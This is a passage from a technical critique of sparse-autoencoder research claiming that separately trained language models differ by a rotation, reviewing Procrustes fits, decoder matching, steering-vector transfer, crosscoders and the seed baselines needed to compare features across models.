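McCann's remaining check, the distance to the nearest permutation, would detect the cyclic shift C, which is itself a permutation. The fitted rotations are 29.6 from the nearest permutation, only slightly less than their distance from the identity, and McCann attributes the difference to searching for the closest permutation. This rules out the possibility that the models differ mainly by a reordering of coordinates. But if C is written in other coordinates, as SCSᵀ for some fixed dense rotation S, it keeps its eigenvalues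 and trace and is no longer close to a permutation, so a single fixed matrix can pass all three checks. A proper test of uniformity would also have to examine the eigenvectors and whether the rotations for different models are independent.

The toy models that shared no trained weights fail the distance check. For d = 64, a random rotation has a distance of about 11.31, with a standard deviation of 0.09. McCann reports distances from 10.80 to 11.25 and counts them as agreeing with the random value to within 5%. But 10.80 is nearly six standard deviations too low, so this rotation leaves some directions partly in place, possibly because the toy model receives position information through a fixed, structured input. If that input uses the same coordinates in every run, those directions aren't free to rotate.

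For Pythia, an approximately random orientation is plausible. Random starting weights have almost no preferred direction, so there is little reason to expect two independent runs to end up with the same orientation. Adam gives some coordinates unusually large values, and a rotation between two models might map one model's outlier coordinates onto the other's, but a handful of such coordinates among 512 would hardly change any of McCann's statistics.

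The randomness of a fitted rotation also doesn't indicate whether the models share features. If the activations of two models had nothing in common and varied equally in all directions, the Procrustes formula would still return a rotation, and it would be exactly uniformly random. Only the improvement in reconstruction and firing patterns can show that a fitted rotation relates the two models.

### Decoders that match too well

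McCann trained a separate SAE on each of the nine models and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the mean maximum cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. This is the most puzzling result, because if a random rotation separated the models' coordinates, the equivariance of the SAE loss would predict maximum cosines near the chance level of about 0.18.

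The match is also much closer than is usual between SAEs trained on the same model. A mean of 0.91 implies that at least 70% of the features exceed 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of 30 to 42% when only the SAE seed differed, though they used a stricter rule. On Pythia-70m itself, Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary SAEs had a mean best cosine of at most 0.32 across SAE seeds. It would be strange if changing the whole network made the dictionaries more alike.

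McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But rotating a model's activations also rotates the decoder directions needed to reconstruct them sparsely. One dictionary could work for both models only if it were generic enough to reconstruct activations in almost any orientation, and then the match would not be evidence of shared features.

A simpler hypothesis is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and changed little during training, so their features would match regardless of what the models had learned. A script that sets the same random seed before each run would easily produce identical starting weights. If a feature drifts independently in two SAEs from the same starting direction, and the two versions end with a cosine similarity of 0.92, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with that starting direction, a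 turn of only about 16 degrees.

Several facts fit this hypothesis:

- The SAEs trained on only 65,536 distinct activations, though possibly with many repetitions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found few stable features on the same model even after 50 million tokens.
- McCann lists about three hours for training the Pythia SAEs on one consumer graphics card. Nine models with seven sites each require 63 SAEs, which leaves about three minutes for each.
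- Korznikov and colleagues observed that an SAE's loss levels off early while its decoder directions stay near their starting values, and they trained on 500 million tokens.
- Wang and colleagues suspected the same effect when two Ordered SAEs trained from one seed on different text matched closely.

The last layer is an exception, with only 62% of features matching. McCann attributes this to each model's output head reading the residual stream differently. But the fitted rotation is supposed to be just as random in the middle layers, so this can't explain why they match so much better. Under the shared-start hypothesis, fewer features match at the last layer because the SAEs there moved further during training.

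McCann doesn't say in the post or the appendices whether the SAEs started from the same weights, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Comparing one model's decoder directions with the anchor's, before and after applying R to that model's directions, would be enough to test it. If the models share features up to a rotation, R should raise the cosines from near chance to a high value. If the match comes from the same starting weights, the cosines are already high before the rotation, and R should reduce them to near chance.

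### Steering vectors

McCann also tested whether steering vectors transfer between the models. On Pythia, each vector was the difference between the mean activations for two contrasting sets of sentences, such as positive and negative ones. Adding one model's vector to another model without rotating it changed the second model's output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed the first model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer and says such vectors steer the opposite way.

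The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't support that description. It measures how far the output probabilities move and is never negative, so it can't show whether an effect has reversed. A random rotation shouldn't reverse the effect either. It makes a direction almost perpendicular to its counterpart, so the two effects should be unrelated.

The proposed remedy is to multiply the steering vector by the fitted rotation before adding it. McCann's evidence on Pythia is only that uncorrected vectors fail, and the post lists the improvement from rotating them as a prediction. Testing the remedy would require steering the second model with the rotated vector and checking for the intended effect.

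### Two checkpoints of one run

McCann also compared two checkpoints from a single training run, using layer 3 of one Pythia model at step 3,000 and at the final step, 143,000. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.907 on its own checkpoint scored −0.86 on the other. A Procrustes rotation raised this to 0.73, but the remaining gap was much larger than at most sites in the comparison between models.

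The fitted rotation has a distance of 16.81 from the identity, about half the value for two separate models. McCann takes this to mean that one training run covers about half of all rotations, which is a large overstatement. By the formula above, the trace is about 371, so the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its starting position is 0.72, and the two checkpoints still have largely the same orientation. The trace of a random rotation is almost never more than a few units from zero, so only an extremely small share of rotations are this close to the identity.

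A rotation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the model was still learning at step 3,000. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the linguistic information in Pythia's activations increases rapidly until about step 10,000. McCann calls the checkpoint comparison the most dubious part of the work, since it covers one layer, one model and one pair of checkpoints.

The distance was also a poor measure of change across the toy model's checkpoints. At the input embedding, the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation. But the activations there had barely changed, since the SAE explained at least 90% of their variance without any correction. The toy model has few distinct inputs, so its embeddings probably occupy only some of the 64 dimensions. The data don't determine the rotation in the remaining dimensions, but those dimensions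 still contribute to the distance.

### What a decisive repeat would include

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations between language models with several of the controls that McCann's experiment lacks. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and they used these directions instead of SAE features. They fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions of 300 other words from one model to another. The 17 models came from five families, and each comparison was between models from different families.

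To judge a transferred direction, the researchers added it to the receiving model's activations and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. They compared these changes with those caused by the receiving model's own direction for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation. Rotations fitted after shuffling the word pairs did not work.

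This is better evidence than McCann's that a rotation preserves meaning between models, because it uses new words and measures the effect on the output. It also confirms that the relation is approximate, because Murphy and Brostow prove that an exact rotation between two sets of directions requires both sets to have the same angles and relative lengths, and in their sets these match only partly. Each direction is also labelled with a word, which makes it clear which directions to pair. SAE features have no such labels, and the result doesn't show that two SAEs would find the same features.

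A shuffled control is necessary because the Procrustes formula always finds the best available fit. Murphy and Brostow measured how well the rotated directions fit and obtained 0.77 for the true pairs and 0.40 for shuffled ones. Shuffling removes the correspondence between individual items, but the fitted rotation still tends to map directions of large variance onto each other.

A repeat of McCann's experiment could separate the remaining explanations as follows:

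| Change or control | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| A different, recorded SAE seed for every model, and far more training data | Does the decoder match come from a shared start? |
| Several SAE seeds on the anchor model | How well can two dictionaries match without any change of model? |
| Fitting the rotation on some passages and scoring it on others | How much of the improvement is overfitting? |
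| Correcting only the mean activation | How much of the failure comes from a shift? |
| A rotation that aligns only the main axes of variance | Does matching the covariance explain the recovered reconstruction? |
| A rotation fitted on shuffled tokens | What does the procedure achieve on unrelated activations? |
| Decoder cosines before and after the rotation | Do individual features correspond? |
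| Steering with rotated vectors | Does the correspondence hold for effects on the output? |

As a different test, McCann proposes repeating the experiment on models with over 10 billion parameters. The rotation account would fail if rotating the activations didn't improve explained variance in those models. This test is too easy to pass, because just lining up the main axes of variance would probably improve a negative score.

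The controls in the table would make a positive result much more convincing. If the models share features up to a rotation, the decoder cosines should start near chance and rise, after the rotation, to about the level found between two SAEs trained on one model with different seeds. They shouldn't rise much higher, because even a perfect rotation would leave the differences caused by the SAE seeds.

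## Related and unrelated checkpoints: maps other than a rotation

For Pythia, McCann tested only a fitted rotation against no correction, so the results can't show whether another kind of map would have worked better. Sweeney compared several maps on the same activations, using pairs of ordinarily trained models. The best map depended on how the two models were related.

### Why exact symmetry doesn't apply

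Unlike a model and its rewritten copy, separately trained models almost never give the same outputs on every input, so there is no guarantee that a rotation relates their activations. Any map between those activations is an empirical fit that has to be validated on new text.

Different outputs don't rule out a rotation at a single layer, though. Retraining only the last layers of a model, for example, would change its outputs but leave the activations in its earlier layers unchanged.

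### A descendant and a separate training run

Further training seems to leave most of a model's coordinates in place. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained starting from the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B Base. When Sweeney paired the two models' coordinates by absolute correlation, 96.2% were paired with the coordinate of the same number. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained from the Math model, and all its coordinates were paired with the Math model's coordinates of the same number. The figure was only 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate training run.

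Sweeney trained a TopK SAE with 6,144 features on layer 14 of the Base model and applied it to the Math model, either unchanged or through a map fitted on Wikipedia text. The score is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance, or one minus explained variance. For Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney fitted maps between the two models' activations, without an SAE. The score for these maps is the share of variance in one model's activations that the map predicts from the other's, token by token, on held-out text.

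| Map | Base SAE on Math model, error (lower is better) | Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, variance predicted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates left alone | 0.673 | −0.971 |
| Fitted permutation | 0.817 | −0.742 |
| Fitted signed permutation | 0.942 | −0.722 |
| Fitted dense rotation | 1.115 | 0.146 |
| Regularized linear map | not tested | 0.467 |

Each kind of map includes the ones above it as special cases. The more general maps gave worse results for the descendant checkpoint and better results for the one from a separate training run.

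The Base SAE had an error of 0.301 on its own model, and a new SAE trained on the Math model had an error of 0.329. The unchanged Base SAE explained 33% of the variance in the Math model's activations, about half of what the new SAE explained. The extra training changed the activations considerably, but none of the fitted rotations accounts for the change.

The error of 1.115 is worse than predicting the mean, but it doesn't show that every rotation is harmful. Leaving the coordinates unchanged counts as a rotation by zero degrees and gives an error of 0.673, so the best rotation for this SAE does at least that well. The Procrustes fit didn't find the best rotation because it minimizes the distance between two sets of activations rather than the SAE's error. A few directions with large variance can dominate that distance, and noise may largely determine the rotation in the others. The fitted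 signs had a similar problem. Wikipedia text produced 29 negative signs between the Base and Math models, but none of them appeared with all four text samples. A bad score after a Procrustes fit is weak evidence that no rotation would work.

The dense rotation damaged steering vectors less. A sentiment vector moved from Base to Math had a larger effect with the rotation than without it (1.34 against 1.18), but one moved from Math to Base had a smaller effect with the rotation (0.79 against 0.94).

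For the separately trained pair, unchanged coordinates score −0.971, close to the −1 expected from unrelated activations of equal size, so the two models' coordinates are almost unrelated. A rotation captures something that reordering the coordinates does not, as expected if models differ by a rotation. But it explains only 15% of the variance, and even the linear map leaves more than half unexplained.

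Part of the gap between 0.146 and 0.467 arises because a rotation can't shrink its predictions. If both sets of activations have the same total size and a is the overall cosine between the mapped activations and their targets, then

R² = 2a − 1

where R² is the share of variance predicted. A score of 0.146 means that a is 0.573. Multiplying the rotated activations by a constant c changes the score to 2ca − c², which is highest at c = a, where it equals a², or 0.33. A rotation combined with a uniform shrinkage would therefore close more than half of the gap. The rest requires stretching some directions more than others.

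Two choices in the test may also have lowered the rotation's score. Sweeney standardized the activations, apparently with a separate scale for each coordinate, which would prevent a perfect score even for two exactly rotated copies. Sweeney also fitted one map for layers 7, 14 and 21 together, although the best rotation could differ between layers. The 0.146 is good evidence against a single rotation for the whole model, but weaker evidence about any one layer.

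A few individual coordinates did correspond across the two training runs. Fifteen of the 1,536 kept the same partner and sign on all four text samples, and six of these had a negative sign. Sweeney pushed each of the six in one model, pushed its partner in the other, and correlated the resulting changes in output scores. The average correlation was 0.189 with the sign corrected and −0.021 without. The effect is real but small, and it covers less than 1% of the coordinates.

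### What identical outputs imply

Suppose two separately trained models did give identical outputs. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that their final-layer activations would then be related by an invertible linear map, which needn't be a rotation. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the activations that the two models' output heads receive for input x, and let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be the matrices that turn them into output scores. The theorem makes four assumptions:

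- Both activations have the same number of coordinates, d.
- The activations of the first model span all d dimensions.
- Both matrices have rank d, so no direction is invisible to the output.
- The scores are equal, Λ₁h₁(x) = Λ₂h₂(x), for every input considered.

A short argument shows why the result holds. Since Λ₂ has rank d, some matrix Λ₂⁺ undoes it, so that Λ₂⁺Λ₂ is the identity. Multiplying both sides of the equation by Λ₂⁺ gives

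h₂(x) = Mh₁(x), with M = Λ₂⁺Λ₁

Substituting this back gives Λ₂Mh₁(x) = Λ₁h₁(x) for every input. Because the activations span the space, Λ₂M = Λ₁. Λ₁ has rank d, so M also has rank d and is invertible. If the output heads have biases, the activations can also differ by a constant shift t, and the map becomes affine, with h₂(x) = Mh₁(x) + t.

The theorem places no other restriction on M, so M can stretch the space. Cain did this in image classifiers without changing any prediction. Stretching the activations changes the SAE's reconstruction problem, so two checkpoints that behave identically may still yield dictionaries that differ by more than a rotation.

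The theorem also covers only the last layer. Two models could reach the same scores through different computations in the middle layers, where researchers train most SAEs. Lee and Kondor extend the result to models whose outputs nearly agree, with an error that depends on how well the output matrix separates different activations.

### Moving an SAE through affine maps

No rotation can relate Pythia-70m, with 512 coordinates, to Pythia-160m, with 768. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead fit two affine maps, one in each direction, between a small model A and a larger model B from the same family:

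h_B ≈ P↑h_A + p↑ and h_A ≈ P↓h_B + p↓

Training minimizes the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty that encourages each to undo the other. To apply A's SAE to B, one maps B's activation down, runs the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. All the maps are affine, so the three steps collapse into a single new SAE:

z = σ(WP↓h_B + Wp↓ + b)

ĥ_B = P↑Dz + P↑b′ + p↑

If P↑ is a rotation Q, P↓ is Qᵀ and both shifts are zero, this is exactly the rotated SAE from the equivariance proof.

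| Small model to larger model | Explained variance, SAE on small model | Explained variance, moved SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the difference in width, since a dictionary moved from Pythia-70m can span only 512 of the larger model's 768 dimensions. But if these were the 512 dimensions with the most variance, the dictionary would miss at most a third of the total variance, so the difference in width is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

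The average also hides large differences between features. Chen and colleagues called a feature structural if it still fired after a language model rewrote a sentence to keep its grammar but change its subject. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while the others tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Steering vectors that set the language of the response varied just as much. A German vector moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B produced German in 83% of responses, compared with 85% for the larger model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%.

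An affine map can account for any rotation between the models, along with shifts and stretches. With this flexibility, a good fit no longer shows that the two models arrange their features at the same angles. Variation between SAE seeds doesn't affect the comparison, since feature 300 of the moved SAE is feature 300 of the original. But the choice of features still depends on the original SAE's seed, and another seed might have produced features that transfer better or worse.

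Chen and colleagues also started training on the larger model from the moved SAE. On Pythia-160m, this saved 30 to 50% of the computation needed to reach an explained variance of about 90%. The features changed direction less during training than randomly initialized ones. Neither result is evidence that an SAE trained on the larger model from a random start would find the same features.

### Matching by firing patterns

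Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained separately on different models. They first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. In the later version, they hypothesize that the feature spaces are similar even if many individual features are not.

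They paired each feature with the one that had the highest firing correlation with it, then compared the decoder directions of the paired features with two scores that a rotation doesn't affect:

- Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds the linear combinations that agree best across the two sets, and averages their correlations.
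- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all features within each dictionary and correlates the two lists by rank.

SVCCA was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. These scores describe only part of the dictionaries, because Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs that shared a feature with another pair. They typically kept about 20% of the pairs and report that the filtering raised the scores significantly.

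An exact rotation would give an RSA of 1, but RSA is too sensitive to small errors for 0.195 to settle whether the map is a rotation. Nearly all features in a large dictionary are almost perpendicular to each other, so the distances between them are almost equal and small errors can change their ranking. Even Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned descendant, which should have nearly the same coordinates, had an RSA of only 0.25.

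Matching features by when they fire solves the coordinate problem without fitting a map between the activations, but Lan and colleagues' version requires both models to split text into the same tokens. It also doesn't reduce the variation between SAE seeds, because each model's SAE is trained separately. Lan and colleagues measured this variation in two small models, using SVCCA to compare two SAEs trained from different seeds. The score averaged 0.376 at matching layers of Pythia-70m and was 0.94 on a one-layer model trained on children's stories.

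The score of 0.70 between the Gemma models falls between these two values. Without SAEs trained from two seeds on the same Gemma model, it's impossible to tell whether the models differ more than two training runs of one SAE would. The low figure for Pythia-70m may partly reflect short training, since those SAEs saw only 100 million tokens. Only 2 to 4% of pairs passed the filters with SAEs trained that briefly.

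### One dictionary for several models

One can train a single dictionary on several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a crosscoder as having a separate encoder and decoder for each source of activations but one shared set of features. Its loss combines the reconstruction errors of all the sources with a joint sparsity penalty. Rotating a model's encoder and decoder can compensate for a rotation of its activations, so each model can have its own coordinates.

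All the models in a crosscoder use the same codes, so a feature fires for all of them by design. To tell which model uses a feature, researchers compare the lengths of its decoder directions:

‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0 means the feature mostly helps reconstruct model 1, and a value near 1 means it mostly helps reconstruct model 2. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to models from different companies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations on matching text.

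A crosscoder can make two models look more alike than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, after training both from scratch. The paper counts 18,940 crosscoder features as shared, with values between 0.3 and 0.7, and 4,136 as specific to one model. But the values didn't fall into clear groups, and the paper concludes that the standard loss overestimates how much is shared when the models' activations differ a lot.

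*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the active features must be selected from each model's activations alone. The researchers trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four models with one to two billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers used only positions where the same stretch of text ended in all four. During training, a vote across the models determined which 128 features were active half the time, and one randomly chosen model determined them for all four the other half. Each model's codes also had to reconstruct the other models' activations.

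The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. With features selected independently for each model, the median correlation between a feature's codes in two models was 0.785. Two earlier joint training methods, universal SAEs and SPARC, had medians of 0 on the same test, so a shared dictionary doesn't by itself make a feature's codes correlate across models.

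Some of the 0.785 comes from the training objective, which rewards codes that work for other models. In an earlier configuration, removing that reward lowered the correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. The models in that run still shared their choice of active features, so the result doesn't show how much they would agree if nothing in training pushed them to. The models agreed less on what the features do. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for a score of each feature's relation to the input and 0.48 for a score of its effect on the output.

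Among features that all four models used, the RSA between decoder directions was 0.31, against 0 for shuffled pairs. This suggests that some of the angles between decoder directions carry over from model to model, but a rotation would preserve all of them.

Ognev and colleagues also compared the dictionary with a direct linear map between the models' activations. The linear map explained 61.0% of the variance on average, while mapping through the shared features explained 72.6%, so the relation between these models seems to be partly nonlinear. The comparison slightly favors the dictionary, because its codes were rescaled using information from the receiving model. In another configuration, replacing that information with a learned constant lowered the dictionary's result by about six percentage points, which is less than the 11.6-point gap here. The linear map's 61.0% is well above Sweeney's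 46.7% for two Qwen models, which suggests that pooling three layers, standardizing the activations or using less text lowered Sweeney's figures.

A jointly trained dictionary uses one SAE seed for all the models, so differences between models can't come from different seeds. But a second joint run might learn different features. Three seeds of the shared dictionary differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance, which is only weak evidence that they contain the same features.

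### The same-model baseline

If 35% of the features in one model's SAE have a match in another model's SAE, but two SAEs trained on the first model share 90% of their features, the models appear to differ a great deal. If the two same-model SAEs share only 40%, most of the missing matches could come from the SAE seeds. A cross-model figure should therefore be reported with the same-model figure, measured with the same dictionary size, amount of training, text and matching rule.

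Ognev and colleagues provide such a comparison. They paired each feature with its best-correlated partner in another SAE:

| SAEs compared | Median firing correlation |
|---|---|
| Two separately trained SAEs, different models | 0.45 |
| Two separately trained SAEs, both on Qwen3 | 0.77 |

A perfect match would score 1, so changing only the SAE seed lowers the score by 0.23. Changing the model lowers it by a further 0.32. This further drop is better evidence of a real difference between models than the 0.45 alone. But the baseline comes from one pair of seeds on one model, and the earlier results on GPT-2 and Gemma show that seed agreement varies widely between models and layers, so each model in a comparison should have its own baseline.

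The right baseline also depends on the method:

| Method | Baseline to report |
|---|---|
| Moving an SAE through a rotation or an affine map | The SAE's score on its own model, and the score of a new SAE on the receiving model |
| Matching separate SAEs by firing or by aligned decoder directions | The same matching between two SAE seeds on each model |
| SVCCA or RSA on paired features | The same score for two SAE seeds on each model, after the same filtering |
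| Training one dictionary on several models | The feature overlap between two joint dictionaries trained from different seeds |

A jointly trained dictionary can exceed the baseline because joint training doesn't require matching features from two separate runs. This is why the shared dictionary's 0.785 is slightly higher than the 0.77 between two Qwen3 SAEs, and it doesn't mean Qwen3 resembles Llama more than it resembles itself.

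Dividing the cross-model figure by the baseline gives a rough correction, but it assumes that a feature's chance of returning under a new seed is independent of its chance of appearing in another model. That is doubtful, since features that return reliably may also be the ones that different models share. A more careful design would train several SAEs on each model, keep only the stable features, and count how many have a counterpart in the other model. If a feature appears in nearly every SAE on one model and in none on the other, the SAE seed is an unlikely explanation for the difference.
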